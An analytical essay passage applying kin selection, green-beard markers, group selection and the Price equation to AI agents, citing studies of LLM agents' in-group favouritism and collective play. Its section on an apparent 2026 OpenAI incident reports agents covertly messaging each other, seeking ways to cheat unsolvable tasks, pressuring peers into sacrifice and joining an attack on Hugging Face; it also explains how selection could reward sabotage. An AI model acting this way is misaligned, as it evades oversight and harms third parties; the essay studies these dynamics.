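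The donation game, with its benefit of 3 and cost of 1, involves no families at all. Suppose that with probability r an agent's partner is certain to be of its own type, and that otherwise the partner comes from the population at random. If a share x of the population cooperates, the expected payoffs are

- cooperators: 3r + 3(1 − r)x − 1
- defectors: 3(1 − r)x

Cooperators lead by 3r − 1, so they spread if r exceeds one third. At r = 0 the population is well mixed and defectors lead by 1, as before. At r = 0.5 cooperators lead by 0.5 whatever their share of the population, so even a few can spread among defectors, whereas a few tit-for-tat players paired at random cannot. Biologists call this tendency to meet others of the same type "assortment".

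Critics object that the general version of Hamilton's rule is close to a tautology. Birch accepts that it predicts little, because anyone who could calculate r, b and c exactly would already know who had reproduced. The rule derives from the more general Price equation, and he defends it as a way of sorting explanations. If a trait that reduces its bearers' own reproduction spreads by selection, something must be bringing those bearers together, and a good explanation has to include that cause.

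Researchers can test the rule as a prediction when they set r, b and c themselves, as Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) did in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. They simulated small robots that pushed food items to a wall and either kept the reward or shared it among the other seven robots in their group. The researchers varied r by changing the number of clones in each group, and ran 20 populations for 500 generations at each combination of five values of r and five of c/b. Sharing became common when r was greater than c/b, became rare when r was smaller, and drifted up or down by chance when the two were equal. The robots had neural networks with only 33 connections and could not recognise one another.

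*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar contrast. Robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help often, whereas those with unrelated partners hardly helped. The robots with unrelated partners still became efficient foragers, so selection improved their capability without making them prosocial. Kin selection also doesn't require an explicit measure of fitness set by an experimenter. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), simulated agents lived, fed and reproduced in a continuous world without one. They could tell their own offspring from other infants, and altruistic feeding of kin evolved.

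### What relatedness means for AI agents

Relatedness (r) depends on which agents meet as well as on whether they share weights, so running on the same model doesn't by itself make r equal 1. Suppose half the agents in a market run on a model that donates and half on a model that doesn't. If they meet at random, r is 0, even though every donor has thousands of identical copies elsewhere. If each firm uses one model and its agents work only with colleagues, r is 1.

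Whether selection favours cooperation among copies also depends on what people copy. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, all the agents ran on the same weights and only their prompts passed to the next generation. Suppose agents in such a market played the donation game, and half the prompts included an instruction to donate. A donation between agents with different prompts would help a rival prompt to spread, even though the agents had identical weights.

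| What operators select and copy | Who works together | r | Cooperators' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copies of one model | 1 | +2 |
| Weights | A random mix of models | 0 | −1 |
| Prompts, all on the same weights | Agents with one prompt | 1 | +2 |
| Prompts, all on the same weights | A random mix of prompts | 0 | −1 |

Selection can also act on lineages, when developers choose which model to build on. Fine-tuned variants of one model differ in only some respects, but r depends on whether they have kept the disposition in question. Suppose half of all agents descend from a base model that donates and half from one that doesn't, and agents work only with descendants of their own base model. If fine-tuning reverses the disposition in one in ten descendants, r is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and donating still spreads. If it reverses the disposition in one in four, r is 0.25, which is too low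 for donating to spread.

Models from different companies that share only some training data will usually be even less related. The shared text may give them all similar habits, but a habit that every model has does not increase r, because r measures only similarity beyond the average.

That average must be taken over the agents competing to be copied. If a firm runs 100 identical agents and keeps the 50 that earned most, the inherited traits stay the same, however generous the agents were to one another. Kinship favours generosity only if teams of generous copies compete with agents that inherited different traits.

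### Recognition by a marker

Agents that meet at random could still help only their own kind if they could recognise one another. Hamilton imagined a gene that gave its bearers a visible marker and also made them help anyone else who had it. Richard Dawkins later called this the green-beard effect, after a hypothetical gene for green beards. The effect does not require common ancestry. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* counts the association that such a gene produces as relatedness, just as it does any other association.

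For software agents, the marker could be a name, a phrase in the prompt or a habit of style. The difficulty is that an agent can have the marker without the generosity. Suppose 50 agents in 100 have the marker and donate to anyone else who has it, 10 are impostors that have the marker and never donate, and 40 have no marker. When they meet at random, their average payoffs are

- genuine agents: 3 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9
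- impostors: 3 × 0.5 = 1.5
- unmarked agents: 0

Genuine agents do better than unmarked ones as long as they make up more than a third of the agents with the marker, which is Hamilton's condition again. But impostors do better than genuine agents in any mixture, so the impostors' share of marked agents rises past two thirds, and genuine agents then do worse than unmarked ones too. Impostors can arise more easily in software than in animals, because anyone who has seen the marker can type it into a prompt, whereas in animals a mutation must first separate the marker from the behaviour.

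Cryptography can make a marker harder to copy. Agents in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 began signing their messages after one had accidentally impersonated another, and at least 19 of them published keys for checking signatures. A valid signature proves that a message came from whoever holds the key, but not that the holder is generous or even runs on the model it claims to. One agent also seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

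### Language-model agents that favour their own group

People favour their own group even when an experimenter has just made the groups up. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether language-model agents do the same. Each society usually had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then had the agents make single decisions with or without the group labels, and with or without a record of the earlier rounds.

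In one version an agent could only divide the points between the other two, while in the costly version it could also keep points for itself. The table shows, for five of the eighteen models, how many more points agents gave to their own group than to the other. The middle columns separate the effect of the label alone from the added effect of the record. For the last two columns, Chen wrote the record to show either that each group had favoured itself or that the agent's own group had favoured the other.

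| Model | Label alone, free | Label alone, costly | Added by record, costly | Groups favoured themselves | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

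Earlier studies had found strong favouritism towards an agent's own group, but most of it disappeared when giving meant losing something themselves. Under that condition, agents copied what they had seen their group do, and most did the same with strangers who had the same label. When everyone in the record had split the points evenly, favouritism was close to zero. Astra always began with an even split, so it never saw any favouritism to imitate until Chen supplied some. Opus copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

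Chen concludes that the agents were conforming and had no fixed preference for their own group. Relatedness supports this conclusion, because each society ran on one model and an agent was therefore equally related to both groups, at least in its weights. The size of the effect is less certain, because rewording the prompt as plain prose removed the effect of the record in GPT-4.1 Mini and some other models.

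The labels worked somewhat like green beards, since an impostor wearing the right one could have collected points from strangers. Stronger models were harder to exploit in this way once they had some experience with a partner. When a member of their own group had been stingy to them and a member of the other group had been generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider. The four smallest still favoured their own group.

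### Agents that gave up their own tasks

The most striking recent cases of self-sacrifice among AI agents come from the incident in which agents began to sign their messages. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

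Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks, and they looked for a way to cheat that would work for everyone. Some experiments could produce useful information only if an agent risked failing its own task. Some agents tried to recruit volunteers that had little of their computing budget left, sometimes pressing them hard.

One agent received permission to run the experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", a term from video games, and it decided to go ahead. Another promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent urged it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds". The second agent seems to have given in, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. An agent with a very large budget left also hesitated before agreeing, writing "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR could not establish how that attempt ended.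 Another agent volunteered for a test that might end its run, and its transcript stops soon afterwards.

Many volunteers thought they had almost nothing to lose, because they believed the scoring system would disqualify them for having already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so some may have given up a passing score they could have had by cheating. But what influenced their decisions was how much they thought they had to lose. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 22 percent that no model had ever solved.

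Hamilton's rule makes these choices look less extreme. Suppose an agent with a 2 percent chance of success gives up that chance to raise the chances of 100 others by 0.1 percentage points each, or 10 points in total. The sacrifice satisfies the rule if relatedness (r) is above 0.2. For an agent with a 50 percent chance, r would have to be above 5, which is impossible. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment did back out of its own experiment, after judging that the information was not worth the risk to its task.

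The choices fit the rule, but this does not show that kin selection produced them, since nobody was copying the agents whose group did best. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when joining peaked, only 21 showed any sign of doing so to help others, and nearly all of the 100 were seeking information about the scoring system. An AI classified the agents this way, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

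### Explanations without selection

One explanation is training on a shared reward. The essay *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* describes a hypothetical case in which five agents each receive a reward equal to the group's total number of correct answers. If one agent gives up its own answer and two others succeed as a result, everyone's reward rises by 1, so training reinforces the sacrifice. This can happen without any agent outcompeting another. The model may then keep making sacrifices in a test where agents no longer share rewards.

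OpenAI has trained agents in this way before. Its system for the video game Dota 2 used a setting called "team spirit", from 0 to 1, to control how much weight each of five players gave to the team's average reward instead of its own. This setting worked much like r. If a player gives up 1 unit of reward so that a teammate gains 3, the team's average rises by 0.4, but the player's training reward rises only if team spirit is above about 0.71. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes deliberately building relatedness into agents, with r defined by their tasks and goals.

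It is not known whether the agents in the incident had shared a reward. OpenAI confirms that it trains its models to work together through a special tool, and believes that the agents' unsanctioned collaboration grew out of this training. That would explain why the agents looked for one another, but not why some gave up their own tasks.

A reader of the essay suggested instead that the agents had learned to follow instructions they came across while working. If so, sacrifice should depend on how hard others pushed for it. If shared reward was the cause, sacrifice should depend on how much the agent thought the group would gain. In METR's cases, recruiters pressed several of the volunteers, but the earliest experiments were the agents' own idea.

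In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, also lists shared objectives as a possible cause. Rubin's other two possible causes are that models learn to be agreeable, so they may give in to repeated requests, and that they have read countless human stories of solidarity and self-sacrifice. Imitating those stories would explain the vocabulary of sacrifice, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Other companies' models have read similar stories, yet according to the essay on reward sacrifice, Anthropic's agents did not cooperate as smoothly in that company's own experiments.

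*Liquid intelligence* offers another hypothesis, that these agents barely distinguish themselves from others. Developers reward the model that generates an agent's text, not the agent, so training gives the model little reason to keep one agent's interests separate from another's. The paper also casts doubt on the shared-reward explanation, citing a small test of how models cooperate with copies of themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, differed only very slightly from the much older GPT-4.1 Nano. But most of the activity came from an unreleased model, which the test could not include.

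A weak tendency to help, whatever its source, would have been enough for the volunteers who thought their own chances were gone. Shared reward is the most plausible explanation for any stronger tendency, but this is unconfirmed.

### Care for copies only

Selection could still strengthen such a tendency. If operators run teams of identical agents and copy the teams that get the best results, r is 1, and any sacrifice spreads if the others gain more than the agent loses. Full siblings, with an r of one half, would need to gain twice as much. An agent could even end its own run for a small gain to its team. Few animals work entirely among exact copies of themselves, but companies can easily arrange this for software. Kinship is therefore one of the strongest ways selection could produce self-sacrificing AIs, and it doesn't require memory, reputation or any understanding of what others feel.

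But under the same rule, an agent has no reason to help an unrelated agent, however much the other would gain. The same applies to people, who share neither an agent's weights nor its prompt, unless something else makes helping them worthwhile.

Relatedness can also be negative. *Kinship underlies costly cooperation in Mosuo villages* explains that two individuals may be less related to each other than either is to their local group. Selection can then favour harming others at a loss to oneself. Suppose agents of one lineage recognise outsiders and give up 1 unit of fitness to reduce the fitness of each one they meet by 3. If the lineage makes up a share x of the population and meetings are random, its members lose 1 − x on average and outsiders lose 3x. Once the lineage exceeds a quarter of the population, outsiders lose more than members do, and the harmful behaviour spreads.

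## Competition between groups

Rivalry within a team of exact copies does not change which traits spread, because the traits are the same whichever member people copy. Most teams will be mixed, however, and defectors in them do better than cooperators. Cooperation can still spread if teams compete with one another and those with more cooperators grow faster. The share of cooperators may even rise in the whole population while falling in every team.

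### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Suppose two firms each run 100 agents that play the donation game with random colleagues. In the first firm 80 agents cooperate, and in the second 20 do. At the end of a period, each agent has one copy plus, on average, one more for every unit it earned. A cooperator in the first firm earns 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 and so has 2.4 copies, while a defector there has 3.4. In the second firm, a cooperator has 0.6 copies and a defector has 1.6.

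| | Cooperators | Defectors | Share cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm, before | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| First firm, after | 192 | 68 | 74% |
| Second firm, before | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Second firm, after | 12 | 128 | 9% |
| Both firms, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both firms, after | 204 | 196 | 51% |

The share of cooperators fell in both firms, but the first firm grew to 260 agents and the second only to 140, so more of the population now works in the firm where cooperation is common.

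In the early 1970s the population geneticist George Price found an equation that separates the two effects. For groups that start at the same size, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z)/w̄ + E(W ΔZ)/w̄.

- Δz̄ is the change in the share of cooperators in the whole population.
- Z is the share of cooperators in a group, and ΔZ is the change in that share.
- W is the average number of copies per agent in the group, and w̄ is the average for everyone.
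- Cov(W, Z), the covariance, measures how strongly growth goes together with cooperation across groups. E(W ΔZ) is the average over groups of W times ΔZ.

The firms have 2.6 and 1.4 copies per agent, so w̄ is 2. The covariance, which measures selection between groups, is 0.18 and adds 0.18/2 = 9 percentage points to the share of cooperators. The average, which measures selection within groups, is −0.16 and subtracts 0.16/2 = 8 points, leaving a net gain of 1 point.

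That gain is temporary if the firms continue unchanged. Under the same rules, cooperators make up 53 percent of all agents after the second period, 51 percent after the third and 43 percent after the fourth. By then, 95 percent of the agents belong to the first firm, so there is hardly any competition left between firms, and defectors are taking over within the first. Cooperation can last only if new groups that differ from one another keep forming.

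### Many groups, few migrants

In 2006 the mathematical biologists Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak modelled one way this could happen. Individuals play the donation game within their own group, and those that earn more reproduce faster, adding offspring to the same group. A group that reaches its maximum size may split in two, with its members divided at random, and another group then dies out to make room. Cooperative groups grow faster, so they split more often. Splitting also restores the differences between groups, since a group of five cooperators and five defectors will often divide unevenly.

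With m groups of maximum size n, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > 1 + n/m.

Here "favours" means that a single cooperator's descendants are more likely to take over the population than they would be by luck alone. In the running example, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, n/m has to be below 2. There must therefore be more than 5 groups if each can have up to 10 members, and more than 50 if each can have up to 100.

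The condition holds when there are many groups, groups seldom split, and payoffs affect reproduction only slightly. It also assumes that nobody changes groups. With migration, the right-hand side becomes 1 + z + n/m, where z is the average number of migrants a group sends out before it splits. In the running example, an average of one migrant per group lowers the limit on n/m from 2 to 1, and an average of two rules out cooperation.

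Language-model agents may not migrate readily. In Chen's experiments, agents did not leave their group for a richer one even when the move was free, although many agents based on weaker models did move once the richer group had invited them. Among businesses, however, operators would cause most migration, for example by copying a competitor's prompt.

Traulsen and Nowak also assume that every group competes equally with every other. *The cancellation effect at the group level* lists several group selection models that make this assumption. The assumption matters because a cooperative group gets little advantage from its cooperation when it competes mainly with equally cooperative neighbours.

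### Selecting hens by the cage

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and egg producers have trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can favour hens that are productive because they harm their cagemates. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reported an alternative that he had begun testing in 1982. He housed the offspring of each father together in a cage of nine and then bred from the whole family or from none of it. Yearly mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, this was about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone.

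Selecting individual birds from the same original stock had the opposite effect. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, recall that the individually selected hens laid fewer eggs over the year, pulled out one another's feathers and died more often, while the group-selected birds had nearly perfect plumage. Both programmes were meant to produce better layers, but individual selection favoured hens that did well whatever happened to their cage-mates, while group selection favoured cages in which all the hens did well.

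Muir's cages contained half-siblings, so the experiment could not separate the effect of selecting by cage from the effect of housing relatives together. The quail experiment tested the effect of housing. Muir and his co-authors kept 16 birds to a cage, either half-siblings or birds from different families, and bred for weight at 43 days, counting any bird that died earlier as weighing zero. In both lines they ranked individual birds with the same statistical method, which uses information from a bird's relatives. When those relatives share a cage, a bird's rank automatically reflects, in part, how its cage has performed.

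Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6 percent in the family cages and 8.5 percent in the mixed ones.

A bird's own weight is a poor guide for breeders because it leaves out most of the inherited variation that affects the whole cage. The inherited variance in a quail's effect on its own weight was 24.6, while the variance in its effect on any one cagemate was only 1.04. But each quail had 15 cagemates, so the variance of its total effect on them was 15² × 1.04 = 234.

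Muir and colleagues also calculated that breeders could get nearly the best possible results by giving the group's performance 20 percent of the weight in their decisions. If something similar holds for software, an operator could keep rating agents mainly by their own work, as long as the team's results also had some weight.

### Whether group selection is kin selection in other terms

Biologists have argued about group selection since the 1960s, when V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that cooperation evolves because cooperative groups do better than selfish ones. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* explains that this proposal overlooks the defectors that outcompete cooperators within each group. Modern versions, usually called multilevel selection, account for competition both between and within groups, and the same study treats them as equivalent to kin selection.

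Across the two firms, a cooperator's partner is a cooperator 68 percent of the time, and a defector's partner is a cooperator 32 percent of the time. The difference, 0.36, is relatedness (r) in Hamilton's sense. His rule requires r to be more than one third here, so cooperation should spread, but only just, as it did. It is also the case that 0.36 of the variation in cooperation lies between the firms rather than within them. In this example, saying that selection between groups outweighs selection within them means the same as saying that rb is greater than c.

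Traulsen and Nowak considered group selection a process of its own, and other biologists responded by deriving the same results from kin selection. If both methods make the same predictions, an experiment on cooperation cannot decide between them. The remaining dispute is mostly about which description gives the better explanation. *Multilevel Selection in the Margins* (2025) found that undergraduate biology textbooks generally dismiss multilevel selection as unimportant and give it fewer examples than kin selection.

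Thinking in terms of groups is useful to people who breed animals or software because they can select between whole groups, such as cages of animals. This can work even without family ties within the groups. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes experiments by Michael Wade, who put flour beetles into groups at random and bred from the groups with the largest or the smallest populations. Population size responded to selection in both directions, whereas selecting individual beetles was not effective. Random groups differ only by chance, but those differences can be enough when the experimenter keeps or discards whole groups.

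### 512 simulated users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when people copy the AI assistants that earn the most. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and turn them into code. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half asked for a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game.

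The games lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many of the others had cooperated.

- **Public goods:** Each player keeps 1 unit or pays it into a pool, which doubles and is then divided equally among everyone.
- **Collective risk:** Everyone receives 2 units if at least half the players give up 1 unit each.
- **Common resource:** Players harvest a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the smaller of two amounts, it recovers completely. If everyone takes the larger amount when it is full, it disappears for good.

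The simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, users played in random groups of 4 or 64 until each had played four games. Users then copied one another's model and attitude by the Fermi imitation rule, and a few changed model or attitude at random. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations each and averaged the last 100 generations. Welfare in the table runs from 0 percent, for the lowest total payoff possible in the game, to 100 percent for the highest.

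| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games. The 23 percent welfare score for collective risk is slightly worse than the 24 percent a group of 64 would score if nobody contributed. Welfare can fall below 24 percent only if some players contribute and the group still misses the threshold. Selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini alone made up 80 percent of the final population in the collective risk game and 65 percent in the public goods game.

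Groups of four did much better, though not always because collective users outcompeted selfish ones. If attitude had no effect on earnings, random changes would keep the collective share at about 50 percent, and it ended above that only in the common resource game. Gemini also contributed a lot to that game's high welfare. By the end, 84 percent of users had Gemini, split almost equally between the two attitudes, and in groups of four Gemini's selfish strategies preserved the stock nearly as well as its collective ones. But groups of 64 using Gemini achieved only half the possible welfare, even when every user was collective.

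Willis and colleagues attribute the survival of collective users in small groups to group selection. A group of four is more likely than a group of 64 to consist entirely of collective users, and such groups can earn enough to make up for what collective users lose in other groups. This is probably not the whole explanation, because groups formed at random and lasted for only one game. The researchers also raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which should have made lucky groupings matter less, but the results hardly changed.

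Two simpler differences between the group sizes also favour cooperation in small groups, and neither requires competition between groups. A player who pays 1 unit into the public goods pool gets half of it back in a group of four but only one thirty-second in a group of 64, so the net cost almost doubles, from 0.50 to 0.97. One player's choice also visibly changes the number of cooperators in a group of four, so the others can respond to it, but in a group of 64 the change is too small to notice.

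The finding that large groups carry a greater risk of poor outcomes is better supported than the explanation for it. It held when Willis and colleagues made selection four times weaker or four times stronger. But their agents could not talk, build reputations or single out a defector, and the users cared only about payoffs. Customers who stay with a familiar brand would slow the decline.

### Selecting prompts and rules by group results

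*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), by Luis Celiktemel, Edward Eichhorn and colleagues, describes a closer counterpart to Muir's experiment with hens. According to Huynh and colleagues' summary, prompts evolving under individual selection came to favour defection, while those under group selection remained prosocial. The Price equation predicts this prosocial outcome when selection between groups outweighs selection within them.

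Constitutional Evolution, a method also from 2026, selects the rules of whole societies. Language-model agents try to survive in a simple grid world under a shared written constitution. Each society receives a score from 0 to 1 based on its productivity, survival and level of conflict. A language model writes new versions of the constitutions, and the highest-scoring ones continue. Three populations evolve side by side and exchange their best constitutions every five rounds.

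| Constitution | Score |
|---|---|
| Adversarial rules | 0 |
| "Be helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5, which knew how the score worked | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 0.556 |

Selection here depends only on the society's score, so individual agents cannot gain from it at their society's expense. The evolved rules eliminated conflict, which is not very surprising because conflict was part of the score. More surprisingly, the agents hardly communicated. Social actions made up 0.9 percent of their actions under the evolved rules, compared with 62.2 percent under rules that led to more communication. Selecting by group results produced a peaceful and productive society, but it may have been peaceful because agents left one another alone. A score that also counted help to struggling members might have produced different rules.

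### Repeated play and team rivalry

Rivalry between groups can also change how existing agents behave, without any selection. According to the theory of super-additive cooperation, repeated interaction and competition between groups reliably sustain human cooperation only when combined. Tonini and Galke tested this idea on three small language models in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025). Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and either player could end a match early.

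In the first condition, all six agents played one another and each tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, they formed two teams of three, played only against the other team and tried to get the highest team score. In the third, they played both teammates and opponents and tried to get the highest team and personal scores. The table gives the share of cooperative moves.

| Model | Repeated play | Team rivalry | Both |
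|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The combination raised cooperation in Qwen3 and Phi-4. Cogito cooperated most under team rivalry alone, but it did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so its moves may not reflect much strategy.

The increase came mainly from matches between teammates, and the instructions may be enough to explain it. Two teammates who cooperated earned their team 6 points a round, compared with 5 if only one defected and 2 if both did. An agent told to maximise the team's score should therefore cooperate with teammates even if rivalry has no effect on it. In the condition with rivalry alone, no agent was matched with a teammate.

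Tonini and Galke also measured the first move of each match, when agents did not know who their opponent was. First-move cooperation was highest in the combined condition for Qwen3 (39 percent) and Phi-4 (43 percent). They interpret this as support for the theory, but two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so agents had some reason to cooperate in case the unknown opponent was one of them. Separating the effect of rivalry from that of the instructions would require a condition in which agents have the same team goal but no opposing team to beat.

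### When the whole population is one small group

Small groups help cooperators in Traulsen and Nowak's model, but other results seem to contradict this. In the collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues used, selection favoured the lowest contributor in a population of six. At moderate and high risk, a population of only seven or eight was enough for selection to favour a fair contributor instead.

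The two results are consistent because they differ in whether agents share the benefits of cooperation with the same agents they compete against to be copied. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, an individual helps only members of its own small group, and the groups compete in a much larger population. In the population of six, each agent shares one pool with the same five agents it competes against. With only one group, the between-group part of the Price equation is zero.

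An agent in such a population can even gain by making everyone poorer. Suppose an agent in a population of N donates, losing 1 while another agent gains 3. The average of the others rises by 3/(N − 1), so the donor falls behind that average by 1 + 3/(N − 1). This gap is 4 in a population of two, 1.6 in a population of six and 1.1 in a population of thirty. In an infinite population it would be 1, which is just the donor's own loss.

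Suppose instead that the agent gives up 1 unit to destroy 3 units belonging to another agent. It gains 3/(N − 1) − 1 relative to the average of the others. In a population of three, it comes out 0.5 ahead, although the three agents together have lost 4. With four agents it breaks even, and with six it falls behind by 0.4. Operators who keep only the best of two or three agents working on a shared task could therefore reward sabotage.

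*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* varied the number and size of groups. A single group of two produced very little cooperation. Adding more groups of two increased cooperation, up to a limit. Larger groups also increased it, in contrast to Traulsen and Nowak's condition. The results differ because the study concerns repeated dealings between players, and a player in a larger group gains less from holding one partner back.

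Dividing a population into more groups does not always increase cooperation. With 120 players, group structure increased cooperation when the benefit was 1.5, reduced it when the benefit was 3 and made no difference when it was 6. To encourage cooperation, an operator would do better to keep the number of competing teams high than to make each team as small as possible.

### Firms and agent teams as groups

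A team of agents sold and copied as one product is the closest equivalent to one of Muir's cages. The team might have a planner, a programmer and a reviewer that looks for mistakes in the code. The buyer sees only the finished program, so a reviewer that hides the programmer's errors to make itself look good makes the whole team less likely to sell. If the developer copies or discards the three agents' prompts together, no prompt can spread at the expense of the others.

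A firm with thousands of agents can also grow or fail as a unit, but selection inside the firm matters just as much. If managers keep the support agents that close the most tickets, an agent can improve its chances by passing difficult customers to its colleagues. The firm is then selecting agents individually, like a breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs. Competition between firms may eventually select against this, but by then the uncooperative agents may have spread through most of them. Firms also copy successful agents from one another, which makes the firms more alike and weakens selection between them.

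Temporary teams in an open marketplace are even weaker candidates. Their members meet for one job and then compete separately for the next, much like the users in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. Paying the whole team for the result would help only if future clients also judged each member partly by their past teams' results.

Even where groups work well, the cooperation they favour may not extend to outsiders. In Tonini and Galke's combined condition, agents cooperated less with the other team than with their own. People behave similarly. In *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, Van Lange and Bergmann argue that people often mistrust outsiders intuitively and so favour their own group. Each side then takes the other's favouritism as evidence that its own mistrust was justified. If one group's gain is the other's loss and people feel threatened,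 the mistrust can develop into hostility and sometimes hatred.

Selection can reward groups for harming each other even if their members feel no hostility, for the same reason that it rewards sabotage in a small population. If a firm spends 1 unit to cost a competitor 3, it gains 2 relative to that competitor. When only two firms exist, selection depends only on this relative gain. With ten firms, the attack lowers the average of the other nine by only a third of a unit, so the attacker falls behind that average, and the eight uninvolved firms benefit most. Group selection is therefore most likely to produce aggressive agents in a market dominated by a few large firms.

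## When sincere concern outcompetes calculated cooperation

Reciprocity, kinship and competition between groups can reward helping, but a calculating agent can gain the same rewards. It donates when a partner will return the favour, when others are watching or when its own copies benefit, and otherwise it keeps its money. An agent that cares about its partners also donates when it has nothing to gain, which costs it 1 each time in the running example. Selection will favour the caring agent only if its concern earns it more than these donations cost.

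### Emotions as commitments

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank argued that a conscience can do its owner more good than harm if other people can see it. People who blush when they lie may be caught and embarrassed, but they have a great advantage in dealings that require trust, as long as others know that they blush.

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* uses a puzzle from the game theorist Thomas Schelling to explain the problem. A kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but he doesn't believe her, because she would lose nothing by breaking the promise. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that the kidnapper could expose her if she talked. Few victims have such a crime to confess. Frank's solution is that emotions can make a promise believable,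 because someone who would feel terrible about breaking her word has a reason to keep it.

The donation game has the same problem if the players move in turn. The sender can pay 1 to give the receiver 3, and the receiver can then pay 1 to give the sender 3. They will never meet again, and nobody else will hear what they did. A calculating receiver keeps the 3. A sender who expects this gives nothing, so both end up with 0. If the receiver would feel too guilty to keep everything, and the sender can tell, both donate and both end up with 2. Guilt makes the receiver give up 1 of its 3, but without it the sender would have given nothing.

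The evolutionary theorist Matthijs van Veelen argues in *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book* (2021) that commitment explains human morality better than kinship or repeated meetings do. Other primates also live in groups and meet repeatedly, but they cooperate much less. Humans plan joint projects, in which one person often has to invest before the others do their part.

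A conscience is an advantage only if senders can distinguish caring receivers from calculating ones. Caring receivers earn 2 whenever a sender trusts them and calculating ones earn 3, so caring receivers do better only if senders trust them more than one and a half times as often. If senders trust 90 percent of caring receivers and 50 percent of calculating ones, the averages are 1.8 and 1.5. If they trust 70 percent of the calculating ones instead, the calculating receivers' average rises to 2.1.

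Calculating receivers will probably not disappear either, because checking takes effort. Suppose a perfect check lowers the sender's payoff by 0.1, and a share x of receivers care. A sender who checks gets 2x − 0.1 on average, and one who trusts everyone gets 3x − 1. Once more than 90 percent of receivers care, senders do better without checking, and calculating receivers begin to spread again.

Other emotions can work the same way. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that anger leads people to punish cheats even when they would decide against it if they calculated coolly. If potential cheats know this, an angry person may seldom have to punish anyone.

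A review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books found a paradox in the idea that people do better for themselves by not calculating what is best for them. The paradox is less serious for a theory of selection, because an agent can inherit a conscience without choosing it for its advantages.

A more serious difficulty is that a blush is a marker, like a green beard, so an agent that blushed and cheated anyway would get the 3. Frank's theory therefore works best if the emotion causes both the visible sign and the honest behaviour, so that an agent can't have one without the other. People find it hard to blush on purpose, but a language model can write an embarrassed apology whatever it is about to do.

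### Letting preferences evolve

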